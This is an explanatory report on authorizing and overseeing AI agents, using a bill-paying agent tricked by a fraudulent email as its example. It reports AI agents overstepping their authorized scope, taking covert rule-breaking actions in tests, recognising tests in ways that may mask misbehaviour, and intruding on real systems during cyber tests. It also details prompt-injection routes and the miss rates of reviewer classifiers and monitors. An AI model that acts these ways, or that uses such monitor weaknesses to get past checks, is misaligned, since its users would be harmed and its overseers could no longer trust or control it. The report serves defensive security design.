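FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*, another opinion article, recommends reducing an agent's privileges when its behaviour changes materially. The system only has to detect that the agent's behaviour no longer matches its record, without explaining why.

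### Behaviour in tests

A developer can also put an agent in situations where it would gain from misconduct and count how often it misbehaves, but the agent may recognise the test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked models to tell test transcripts from transcripts of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for the human baseline. This shows that models can often recognise a test when asked, but not that they behave differently because of it.

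Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues provide evidence on that second point in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research. They trained OpenAI's o3 to follow written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a restriction. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' reasoning often included statements that the situation looked like a test, and when the researchers manipulated this awareness, the models took fewer covert actions the more aware they were. The researchers therefore couldn't rule out that this awareness produced part of the improvement.

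An agent with good intentions can also intrude on systems it has no permission to enter. In incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, its models acted against real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to TechRadar, the models had been told they were in an offline simulation, but a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left the test machines connected to the internet. If the models believed this, they thought they were attacking practice targets and their aim may have been entirely proper, but they still intruded on real companies.

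Tests are more informative when they measure whether an agent stays within its authority, because an evaluator can observe that directly. If a model keeps exceeding its authorized scope in tests, the developer can establish this by comparing the model's actions with that scope. The developer can do so without knowing whether the model was overeager, confused or pursuing an aim of its own, but would need to know that to fix the model.

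### The model's internal activity

While a model produces text, it computes millions of intermediate numbers, and researchers can look in them for patterns that the text doesn't show. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the standard school method of carrying the 1. A model's stated reason can therefore differ from its internal computation even when nobody has a motive to deceive.

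A probe is a simple classifier that turns a model's internal activity into a score. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research trained probes on simple examples of honest and deceptive text from Llama-3.3-70B, then tested them on more realistic cases, such as one where the model concealed insider trading. At a threshold that falsely flagged 1% of ordinary conversations, the probe caught between 95% and 99% of the deceptive responses.

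That result would be impressive for a research tool, but a payment system must process many honest requests. Suppose one payment request in 10,000 is deceptive and the probe performs as well as it did in the study. Among a million requests, it would catch at least 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so more than 99% of its alarms would be false. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues judge current probes insufficient as a robust defence.

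The bank also can't inspect the internal activity of a model that runs on another company's machines. It would have to rely on the provider's report, which would itself need to be verified. Even if the bank had full access, a probe for deception should find nothing wrong with an agent that believes the fraudster's account number is the correct one.

Hardware attestation can help with part of the access problem. A protected part of a processor measures the software it has loaded, usually by computing a short digital fingerprint, and signs the result with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. A bank can then check remotely whether the fingerprint matches that of an approved version. If the measurement covers the model and its instructions, a match shows that neither has been replaced. But the same model with the same instructions will pay the supplier after reading a genuine bill and the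 fraudster after reading the altered one. Attestation can't distinguish these cases because the agent's aim isn't a separate piece of code that the processor could measure.

### Weighing intentions, or keeping them out of the decision

All of this evidence is imperfect, but Shi and colleagues think authorization should still use it. Under their proposal, belief-aware access control, a policy would also consider the origin of the agent's data, the model's uncertainty and the combined risk of an action. They argue that fixed permissions don't account for what happens inside the agent at the one point where a system can still stop it.

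The best reason to agree is that permitted actions can be harmful. An agent may use the same tool to summarise mail and to search it for password-reset links, and the difference may appear in its reasoning before it appears in any call. In the OpenAI result, 95% of cheating was detected when the reasoning was read and 60% when it was not, which suggests how much a system can miss by ignoring it. Banks already act on suspicion when they hold a human customer's unusual payment.

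NIST takes the other side in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), which it published on 27 October. The ten tenets draw on responses to the draft by Booth and colleagues that had asked how an agent might convey the intent behind an action. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises the protections they call for:

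- Each agent has an accountable identity of its own, separate from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it.
- Its access is minimal, temporary and revocable, and people become involved when the stakes rise.
- The system keeps what an agent is permitted to do separate from what the agent decides to try.
- Access decisions are deterministic, so the same request under the same rules and facts gets the same answer.
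- A tamper-evident record, which the agent can't alter, shows what it did.

NIST says that "guardrails alone are insufficient". To stop a confused deputy, it wants delegation, least privilege, separate policy and deterministic decisions used together. It also concedes that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet.

The case for separating authorization from an agent's stated reasons is strongest when someone is attacking the agent. An attacker who can manipulate the model into making a payment can often get it to write a convincing reason too, so checking the reason often won't stop the attack. A deterministic rule also lets users correct a factual error that led to a refusal.

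A deterministic rule can still make wrong decisions. A rule that permits payments "for the current task" needs some component to identify the task, and models extract such details unreliably, as Zhu and Wang found with their intent certificates. If a model supplies a wrong account number as a fact, the rule will make the same wrong decision every time.

The two positions overlap. Data origin, the most useful fact in belief-aware access control, can come from the system's records, so a deterministic rule can use it without inferring anything about the agent's mind. Shi and colleagues also describe permission management as the most practical way to get constraints that people can verify. The positions differ mainly over scores inferred from the agent's reasoning or internal activity.

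Such scores are safe to use if they can only restrict what the fixed rules already allow. The system could hold a payment or remove a tool when the agent's reasoning looks suspicious, but it could never authorize anything because the reasoning looks reassuring. An attacker gains nothing by making the agent sound honest, and a false alarm causes a delay. At 10,000 false alarms per million requests, those delays are a serious problem, so the approach suits large or irreversible payments better than an €84 bill.

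### Does the task make the motive unnecessary?

A system can often judge a single call by checking whether the action fits the task, without knowing the agent's motive. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a company's test of an assistant that was supposed to file requests for access to data. When a tester mentioned that the dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant skipped the request and tried to change the permissions directly. The article says the assistant was being helpful, which is plausible, but the system should reject the call whatever the motive, because the task was to file a request.

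*Agent Identity Security*, a post on the software vendor Permit.io's site, gives similar advice for an agent that is summarising a customer's invoice dispute and tries to open a payroll folder. The system should deny the call, log it and alert someone, without asking the model why. The post traces most such departures from the assigned task to prompt injection or to faulty software that has mixed up two tasks, both of which call for immediate refusal.

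When an agent does harm, the cause matters more to the team that has to fix the problem than to the victim. The team may need to filter incoming text after a prompt injection, repair its own software after a mix-up, or withdraw a model that pursues an aim nobody gave it. Official definitions can also depend on the cause. TechRadar reports that October 2026 guidance from NIST and two other US agencies treats actions caused by prompt injection as instructed, and so does not count them as "control incidents".

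In the electricity bill example, even verifying the agent's intentions perfectly might help little. Suppose the agent is careful and loyal, and a flawless instrument confirms that it aims to pay the user's supplier. A system that authorizes payments based on good intentions would still send the €84 to the fraudster. Comparing the account number with the saved payee would stop the payment, and would also stop a disloyal agent from paying the same account on purpose.

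Checking that an action fits the task is a weaker substitute for verifying intentions when the task leaves the agent a real choice. Suppose a user asks an agent to pick a new electricity tariff for at most €100 a month, and three honest suppliers qualify. An agent with a hidden preference for one of them can choose it every time. Each contract meets the user's request, so every check on an individual call will pass. Someone could find the bias by varying the order, names and prices of the offers over many trials and comparing the agent's choices, as long as the agent chooses in the trials as it does for real customers.

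## When should a person or a second model approve an action?

When an agent's behaviour looks suspicious, a system can hold the payment, but somebody then has to decide whether to release it. Somebody also has to decide when the account number on a bill doesn't match the saved one, because refusing every mismatch would block genuine bills from suppliers that have changed banks. The policy decision point can therefore escalate an action instead of allowing or denying it, which means pausing the action and passing the decision to a person or a second model.

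### What should trigger a question

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common way to arrange the three answers. The system applies its deny rules first, and nothing can override them. It then applies the rules that allow low-risk actions, and it asks a person about whatever is left. An action's place depends on whether anyone can undo it and how much damage it could do. For the user's agent, the rules might look like this:

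| Proposed action | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Search the mailbox for the bill | Allow | It changes nothing |
| Pay €84 to the saved account | Allow | Small amount, known payee |
| Pay €140 to the saved account | Ask | More than the user expects, though a winter bill could be that high |
| Pay €84 to an account number found only in the email | Ask | Hard to undo, and the system can't confirm the payee |
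| Email bank statements to a stranger | Deny | Impossible to undo, and not part of the task |

An approval rule based on uncertainty is harder to write than one based on an amount. A system could ask whenever a trust score falls between two thresholds, but nobody has established how to set them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested a simpler version, in which a model asks the user when it isn't confident. The model sorted 120 tools by their effects, such as spending money or deleting something, using only their names and descriptions. Yan then simulated a rule against each kind of action. The model let through 14% of the tools that the rule should have stopped. Asking the user about low-confidence cases reduced this only to 11%, because the model was confident in most of its mistakes. It also increased needless stops and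 questions from 4% to 7% of the tools that the rule should have allowed.

Missing evidence is a stronger reason to escalate. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that records where each file came from. If that record is incomplete, the monitor returns "unknown" rather than "allowed" or "violation".

### How often people say yes

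Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic put the share of these prompts that users accepted at 93% in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and at 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates don't prove that users were careless, since most prompts concern harmless commands.

To find out what people overlook, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic used this result to justify changing its own product, and because the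 code wasn't theirs, the testers had less to lose than a developer would on a real project. Even so, 13.6% is a very low refusal rate for a clearly dangerous command.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving, and not growing trust. A system that reads each "yes" as a wish for fewer questions may therefore draw the wrong conclusion. Some users stop the questions themselves. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble that agents had caused with files, and found that user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without prompts. In 31 the prompt told the user too little, for example by showing a routine-looking command that ran whatever code a script contained. (Some reports belong to both groups.)

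Fatigue doesn't explain every missed error. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people worked on programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced code with silent defects. Those who missed defects were often highly confident, and some had evidence of a defect but misread it. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) found that people who supervised an agent avoided manipulative web pages more often, but their attention narrowed to the path the agent had chosen. Someone watching the agent fill in the payment form might check the supplier's name and the €84, which are both correct, and never look for an older bill.

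People may also approve actions simply because they seem useful. Yan asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who had to approve every action allowed 40.3% of these unrequested ones. 88% allowed a call to the airport, and about a third allowed the agent to buy a $25 lounge pass or read private messages. In a second group, a model decided which actions needed a person's approval. It correctly referred all seven, but participants approved 46.1% of them, so a better detector would not have helped.

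### What the prompt should show

An approval prompt usually shows only the next step, and the reason to refuse may come from several steps earlier. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Text planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor, and the tool, recipient and file name all look fine.

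They tested four versions of the approval screen, each with 20 people who judged six safe and six unsafe requests:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instructions and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
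| The same facts, with a summary of the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. The summary seems to help further, with an advantage over the log of 7.9 percentage points after statistical adjustment, but the 95% interval, from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, includes no difference. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, the summary made no difference, and people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen. Participants also rated both detailed screens as much more demanding than the plain prompt. Half of the requests were unsafe, which gave people good reason to stay alert. They would probably do worse with a real agent, whose requests are mostly harmless.

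The experiment comes closest to testing a proposal in *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda based on interviews and a workshop with experts. The agenda suggests giving reviewers a short summary that opens into more detail, a way to check the summary against the raw data, and a display that highlights the riskiest part of the action. It treats the reviewer's attention as the scarcest resource, which fits the evidence on fatigue.

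Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing of AI systems, and two of them co-founded it and hold equity. A fourth co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring agents. The paper discloses that its recommendations could expand the market for both companies. Independent reviewers with no financial interest in either company assessed the paper before publication.

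Their proposal depends on the source of the summary, which Hossain and colleagues build from recorded tool events and never from the agent's own account. For the electricity bill, it might read: "This account number came from today's email. Your saved number for this supplier is different." An agent fooled by the fraudster would instead report that it was paying the usual supplier. However, in a separate test, the monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and a reviewer gets no warning about the others.

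### Approving a plan in advance

NIST warned in August 2026 that too many approval requests cause consent fatigue. It compares this to "MFA bombing", where an attacker who has someone's password sends login requests to that person's phone until they tap "approve". An agent that constantly asks for approval has the same effect unintentionally, and the resulting approvals no longer show that the user accepted responsibility for anything. NIST adds that an agent can use the same channel to ask for passwords, which would let it pose as the user.

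As an alternative, NIST points to "flight plans", which a person approves before the agent acts. It says AI companies are still developing these and gives no test results. Anthropic's data offer some indirect support, since Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users evidently give plans more thought, though a developer may reject a plan because it's poor engineering rather than because it's dangerous.

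For the electricity bill, a useful plan would be to find the bill, pay up to €100 to the supplier's saved account, and stop if the bill lists a different account. The user would approve this plan once, before the agent reads the email, and a component outside the model would enforce it. If the user instead approved a plan to "pay the account on the bill", that approval would also cover a fraudster's account listed there.

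Broader advance rules did badly in Yan's experiment. A third group of 35 participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision. When asked, they approved 66.8% of the actions that went beyond the request, compared with 40.3% in the group that reviewed every action individually. Overall, they blocked 97 of 245 such actions (39.6%), compared with 59.6% in the group without advance rules. The data don't show why, and Yan recruited some of the third group separately, so assignment to the groups wasn't entirely random. The result is stronger evidence against rules for whole categories of action than against a plan for one task, since a rule like "ask me about spending" leaves each payment to be decided later.

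### Models as reviewers

Anthropic's answer to fatigue is auto mode, which replaces most prompts with a second model. It was optional when Anthropic first described it, and by November 2026 it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). The original design handles each action in this order:

1. Tools that only read, and actions covered by a narrow rule from the user, go ahead. So do edits to files inside the project folder, because version control keeps the old copies.
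2. A classifier, which is a model that sorts actions into safe and dangerous, gives a quick yes or no on everything else. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
3. If it flags the action, the classifier looks at the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding.
4. A refusal goes back to the agent with a reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the system asks the user.

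The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the classifier toward a bad decision, and so that the classifier doesn't rely on written reasoning as evidence. It also removes tool results because they may contain planted instructions.

Anthropic measured the system on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Quick check alone | Both checks |
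|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | 8.5% false alarms | 0.4% false alarms |
| 52 real cases where the agent overstepped | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

The second check removes nearly all the false alarms but misses more harmful actions. Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number", though with about nine misses out of 52, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but too readily treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) hasn't agreed to have the project's history overwritten.

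By August 2026, Anthropic was reporting better results for auto mode, which blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the study with paid testers. It missed 7% of artificial attacks from Apollo Research, down from 12% before Anthropic strengthened it. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, three recent Claude models in auto mode each faced 720 prompt injection attempts, and none succeeded. But only 0.09% succeeded when its latest models ran without auto mode, so the classifier had almost no successful attacks to prevent.

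OpenAI has a similar feature for its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes 10,000 actions from internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox and needed no approval. The reviewing model approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven, and the agent had to stop and ask the user in only three cases. On artificial tests, the reviewing model caught 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of three types of prompt injection attack. Testers who adapt their attempts to a reviewing model have still found ways to mislead it, so its catch rate on a fixed test doesn't guarantee that it will stop a determined attacker.

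Independent tests have given much worse results, partly because they use harder cases. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests in which the goal was clear but the permitted scope was not. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that exceeded that scope. More than a third of the actions that changed something were edits inside the project folder, which the classifier never checks. Among the actions it did check, the classifier missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 31.9% of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues say this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because their tasks were deliberately ambiguous, unlike ordinary work. The test also predates the improvements Anthropic reported in August.

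A model that judges single actions well may not prevent much harm over a whole task. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested models that judge each step an agent takes on a computer. The best one classified 79.9% of actions correctly, but when it supervised an agent through 45 complete tasks with hidden hazards, the number that ended unsafely fell only from 17 (37.8%) to 15 (33.3%). *StepGuard* (2026) suggests where such models go wrong. Of its model's 307 false alarms, 134 concerned harmless uses of sensitive tools. Its 268 misses had more varied causes, including risks that built up over several steps.

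A reviewer designed like auto mode would see the user's request to pay the electricity bill and a proposed payment of €84 to an account number. It wouldn't see the email, so it couldn't tell where the account number came from. It could block every account number the user hadn't typed, including genuine ones, or it could let the fraudulent payment through.

### Nine real alarms and a hundred false ones

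Reviewing models share a problem with deception probes, which is that rare harm makes most alarms false. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls and 10 of them are harmful. The reviewing model catches 90% of the harmful calls and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

- real alarms: 10 × 0.90 = 9
- false alarms: 9,990 × 0.01 ≈ 100
- share of alarms that are real: 9 ÷ 109 ≈ 8%

One harmful call gets through. If the system blocks every call the model flags, it stops nine harmful calls but also about 100 legitimate ones. Blocking legitimate calls may be tolerable for a coding agent that can try another way, but an agent paying an electricity bill may have no other way to do it.

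If a person decides instead, they review 109 calls rather than 10,000, which takes about an hour at 33 seconds each, the median time with the summary screen. But the person can only release calls that the model has already stopped, so asking them can't reduce the harm and may increase it. If they refused harmful calls as rarely as Anthropic's testers, they would stop about one of the nine. If they did as well as people with the summary screen, they would stop about seven and also refuse about 14 legitimate calls. These rates come from different experiments, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that asking a person about every alarm can be less cautious than letting the model's refusals stand.

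### Why two agents are not two independent reviewers

Banks often require two employees to approve a large transfer. Gekker and colleagues point out that this works because two people bring different knowledge and make largely unrelated mistakes. Agents trained on similar data are likely to have the same blind spots and to be misled by the same planted text. If one agent proposes a payment and another approves it, the approval may therefore add little. Other researchers have found evidence for this argument, and it doesn't obviously favour either company with a stake in the paper.

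*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same errors, especially when they are accurate, come from the same developer or share an underlying design. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes became more alike as their capabilities rose. Neither paper tested the approval of tool calls.

The cost of shared errors is easy to calculate. If each reviewer misses a harmful call with probability p, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, both miss it with probability

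p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

With p = 10%, two independent reviewers (ρ = 0) both miss 1% of harmful calls. Two identical ones (ρ = 1) both miss 10%, so the second adds nothing. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent opinions n equally correlated reviewers provide:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

It cites a study in which nine model judges from seven families provided only about as much information as two independent judges, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. If that figure applied to our two reviewers, about 5% of harmful calls would get past both. The second reviewer would halve the misses, whereas an independent one would cut them by nine tenths. The second reviewer would also add up to 100 false alarms in the example.

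Using a reviewer model from another company helps, but *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that the reviewer also needs something outside the work to check it against. Two unrelated models that read only the altered bill could both find it normal. A model that also had the saved account number would detect the difference, as would a short program that compared the two numbers.

Gekker and colleagues would rely instead on human review, limits enforced by hardware, or formal verification (mathematical proof that a system has a given property). Anthropic's study weakens the case for human review. Auto mode allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six (5.2%) of those. Adding a person to auto mode would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught a larger share, 14.6%, of the commands that auto mode blocked, so people and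 the model tended to miss the same commands.

### Acting first and asking later

An agent that waits for approval at every sensitive step may be too slow to be useful. Gekker and colleagues propose that it should sometimes act tentatively, and that the system should reverse the action if the reviewer rejects it. They report no tests of this, and they leave open how to decide which actions are reversible, how to limit the overhead of reversing them, and how to show a reviewer a whole chain of actions.

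Claude Code edits project files without review, since version control can restore them. Results from Ji and colleagues show the weakness of sorting actions by type. When the usual command for a clean-up task wasn't available, agents often got the same effect by editing a file that recorded the system's state. Restoring an old copy of that file doesn't necessarily undo the edit's effects elsewhere. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts should show whether the user could recover from the particular action, instead of treating all actions of one type as equally risky.

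Tentative actions work for drafts, calendar entries and scheduled payments, but not for an email containing bank statements, because the user can't take back what the recipient has read. The agent could schedule the €84 payment for the bill's due date and let the user cancel it until then. If the account number has changed, though, the payment should lapse unless the user confirms it, because a tired user may ignore a notice just as easily as click "allow". The user also needs a way to check the number without relying on the email, such as an older bill or a call to the supplier's usual phone number.

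## How can an external system check an agent's identity and authority?

The bank receives a request to send €84 to an account, together with a credential, and has to decide whether to make the payment from these and its own records. It takes no part in any checks that the agent's own software, a second model or the user may carry out beforehand. How much the bank can learn from the credential depends first on whose it is.

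### When the agent logs in as the user

If a user gives an agent their online banking password, the bank can't tell the agent's logins and transfers from the user's. It therefore can't set a lower transfer limit for the agent, and the user can stop the agent only by changing the password. If the agent sends money to a fraudster and the user and the bank later dispute the payment, the bank's log will show that the user made it.

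In a March response to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026) called this sharing of passwords, keys and session cookies the most pressing security threat to agent systems, ahead of any new technical exploit. The foundation develops login standards, so it has an interest in people using them, but NIST shares the concern.

South calls the practice impersonation and wants delegation to replace it. Under delegation, the agent has a credential of its own, and the user explicitly passes it part of their authority. The bank can then give the agent a lower limit than the user, cancel the agent's access without locking the user out, and record both who authorized a payment and which agent made it. (This doesn't yet work for an agent that operates the bank's website through a browser, because it clicks the same buttons as the user.)

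### Four checks on one request

A separate credential helps only if a thief can't use it and the bank can find out whom it represents. In a well-built system, the evidence comes together like this:

1. The operator establishes which program is running. One framework for this is SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, with its companion software SPIRE. SPIRE inspects the running program and compares it with the programs that the operator has registered. If it finds a match, it issues a short-lived certificate and keeps replacing it, so nobody has to store a permanent key.
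2. The agent identifies itself to the bank's authorization server, for example with that certificate. The user logs in there separately and approves the agent. The server issues a token with the user in one field, called "sub" for subject, and the agent in another, called "act" for actor.
3. The server puts a fingerprint of the agent's public key into the token. With every request, the agent sends a short statement signed with the matching private key, which gives the address it is calling and the time. This is proof of possession. Someone who copies the token from a log can't produce the statement.
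4. As in MCP, the server restricts the token to one recipient, here the bank's payment service.

South points to FAPI, a strict profile of OAuth for high-risk services, as the basis for bank transfers. FAPI requires the third step, stronger client authentication, and a log of the user's consent.

All four checks can succeed for an agent that has just read a fraudulent email, and so can hardware attestation. South suggests adding the model's name, version and capabilities to the agent's identity, so that a service can treat some agents as riskier than others. A bank would normally have to rely on the operator's claims about these details. An attacker who takes over the agent's machine can pass a proof-of-possession check by using the private key there.

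### From a scope to a particular payment

A bank that has made these checks knows who is asking but not which payment the token is for. Rich Authorization Requests, the OAuth extension that can name the payee, describe that payment in separate fields. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth, published this extension in 2023. For the electricity bill, the bank's token might contain:

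| Field | Content | What the bank compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The user | The owner of the account that pays |
| Actor | The bill-paying agent | The agents this user has approved |
| Key | A fingerprint of the agent's public key | The signature on the request |
| Recipient | The bank's payment service | Its own identifier |
| Authorization details | One payment of €84 to a given account number | The amount and account number in the request |
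| Expiry | Ten minutes after issue | The current time |

Rich Authorization Requests supply the fifth row, which would include any account number copied from the altered email. But before the bank's server issues the token, it can show the user the fields and tell them they have never paid this account.

The extension defines how to send such details but not a common vocabulary for them. Each service can choose its own fields, so an agent that deals with ten banks may need ten ways to describe the same payment.

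The user may also be asleep when the agent needs approval. South recommends Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication, an OpenID standard that lets the authorization server send the approval request to the user's phone while the agent continues other work. The agent can attach a message explaining its request, but for a payment, the bank should write the important part itself.

### Passing authority to two more agents

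Now suppose that the user's agent hands the bill to a bookkeeping agent, which uses a third agent to make payments. Each should receive less authority than the one before, which engineers call attenuation:

1. The user's agent may pay the electricity company's saved account up to €100 in total this month.
2. The bookkeeping agent may make one payment to that account today, of at most €100.
3. The payment agent may make one payment of exactly €84 to that account within five minutes.

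If the bookkeeping agent finds a different account number on the bill, it can't use that number instead, because the first right doesn't cover it. If the user's agent had received a right to pay any account, adding the fraudster's number would count as a legitimate narrowing, as it would under Progent.

The bank also has to confirm that each handover narrowed the right. One method is token exchange, an IETF standard since 2020. The user's agent presents its token to the authorization server and requests a weaker one for the bookkeeping agent. The server checks the request against its policy and issues a token that keeps the user as its subject and names the bookkeeping agent as the actor. The next handover works the same way. Under the standard, the server's policy determines how much the right is narrowed. The standard also requires the receiving service to base its decision on the user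 and the current agent, with earlier agents recorded only for information. A bank that distrusts the bookkeeping company therefore needs the server to refuse that company a token.

Macaroons, a token design from 2014, let the agents do the narrowing themselves. They rely on a function called HMAC, which turns a key and a message into a short code. Nobody can compute the code without the key, or work back from the code to the key. The bank starts with a secret key k:

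s₀ = HMAC(k, token identifier)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "only the saved account, at most €100")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "one payment, today")

s₃ = HMAC(s₂, "exactly €84, within five minutes")

The user's agent receives the identifier, the first condition and s₁. To narrow the right, it computes s₂ from the next condition, using s₁ as the key, and passes on s₂ instead of s₁. The payment agent receives all three conditions and s₃. It can't remove a condition because it would need an earlier code, which it never received. Adding "at most €500" would achieve nothing, since the bank requires every condition to hold. When the token comes back, the bank uses k to recompute the chain and compares the result with s₃.

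The bank can tell from this that the right only narrowed as it was passed along, but not which agents held it, unless they add that information in a form the bank can verify. Only a service that has the secret key k can check a macaroon, which suits a bank that issues its own tokens. Biscuits, a newer design, use public-key signatures, so other services can check a token without being able to create one.

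### Inside the bank

A payment also passes through several of the bank's own programs, such as a fraud check and a ledger, and an attacker may have compromised one of them. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) proposes a token for these internal steps. The bank's public payment service exchanges the agent's access token for a signed transaction token, which lasts a few minutes at most and can contain the user, the amount and the account number. Each later program checks the signature before acting, so a compromised fraud check can't redirect the money unnoticed or easily create a payment that no customer requested.

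A transaction token normally passes from one program to the next unchanged, unlike the tokens that the three agents pass along. It keeps the facts of a request fixed but does not narrow the permissions at each step. It works only inside one trust domain, a group of systems under common security rules.

An agent's access token may expire before a scheduled payment is due, such as when the agent arranges on Monday for the bank to pay on Friday. The draft allows an internal program to start the transaction with a statement signed by that program. The bank then relies on its own record of Monday's request and on rules about which programs may act for a customer.

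*Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) adapts the idea without defining a new kind of token. The April 2026 version of the draft has one field for the agent that acts and another for the person or system that set it to work. An agent that works independently may leave out the second field. If it does, the bank's later programs can't use that field to connect the payment to a person.

### Asking a server, or relying on the token

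Token exchange and macaroons differ mainly in whether the agents have to contact a central server.

| | Token exchange | Macaroons and Biscuits |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | One request to the server at each handover | No request needed |
| Handover while the server is unreachable | Impossible | Possible |
| Oversight | The server can record or refuse each handover | The issuer may not know that a handover took place |
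| Revocation | The server can stop issuing tokens at once, but may not be able to recall those already issued | Copies keep working until they expire, unless the service that checks them knows of the cancellation |

Revocation is easiest when the same organisation issues and checks the token. If the bank cancels the original macaroon's identifier, every narrowed copy fails, because all of them contain it. Revocation is harder when it starts at a different organisation. Suppose the user dismisses the agent on the agent's own platform, but nobody tells the bookkeeping company or the bank. They still hold what they need to complete a payment. South describes revocation across such chains as largely unsolved.

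The Shared Signals Framework, also from the OpenID Foundation, is a partial remedy. It lets organisations notify each other of security events almost immediately, including when somebody has lost access. A related protocol, OpenID Provider Commands, lets a login provider tell a service to end a particular account's session. Both work only if the receiving organisation supports them and acts on the message.

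Short expiry times help less with agents than with people, because an agent can do a lot in ten minutes. At one €84 payment a second, it could make 600 payments, worth €50,400. South therefore suggests limiting the number of operations as well. A token for one payment caps the loss at €84, even if notice of the cancellation never reaches the service. But the service has to record the token's use, and if several services accept the token, they have to share that record.

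Cancelling a token also leaves the agent's registration in place, which an attacker may be able to use to get a new token. After a compromise, South wants the organisation to delete the agent's identity everywhere and remove it from every access list. Deletion is more urgent for agents whose tasks run for weeks, because they need an identity that outlasts the user's login session.

### What a signed mandate proves

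A shop, a card company or a court may later want to know what the user agreed to, and the bank's token is poor evidence of that. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) tries to provide better evidence with mandates, which are cryptographically signed records of the user's instructions. As South described the protocol in October 2025, an Intent Mandate first records the general instruction, for instance to pay this month's electricity bill if it is under €100. A Cart Mandate then records the specific purchase, here €84 to a particular account. The user normally approves the Cart Mandate too, but if the user authorized the task in advance, the agent can create it itself, provided the purchase meets the Intent Mandate's conditions exactly.

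With these signed records, a bank can detect any later change and compare the payment with the user's instruction. The user would also find it hard to deny having given the instruction. This makes the records more useful than a log entry, but the signature proves only that someone used the user's key, so the bank can't tell whether the user read the screen or whether a thief had the phone.

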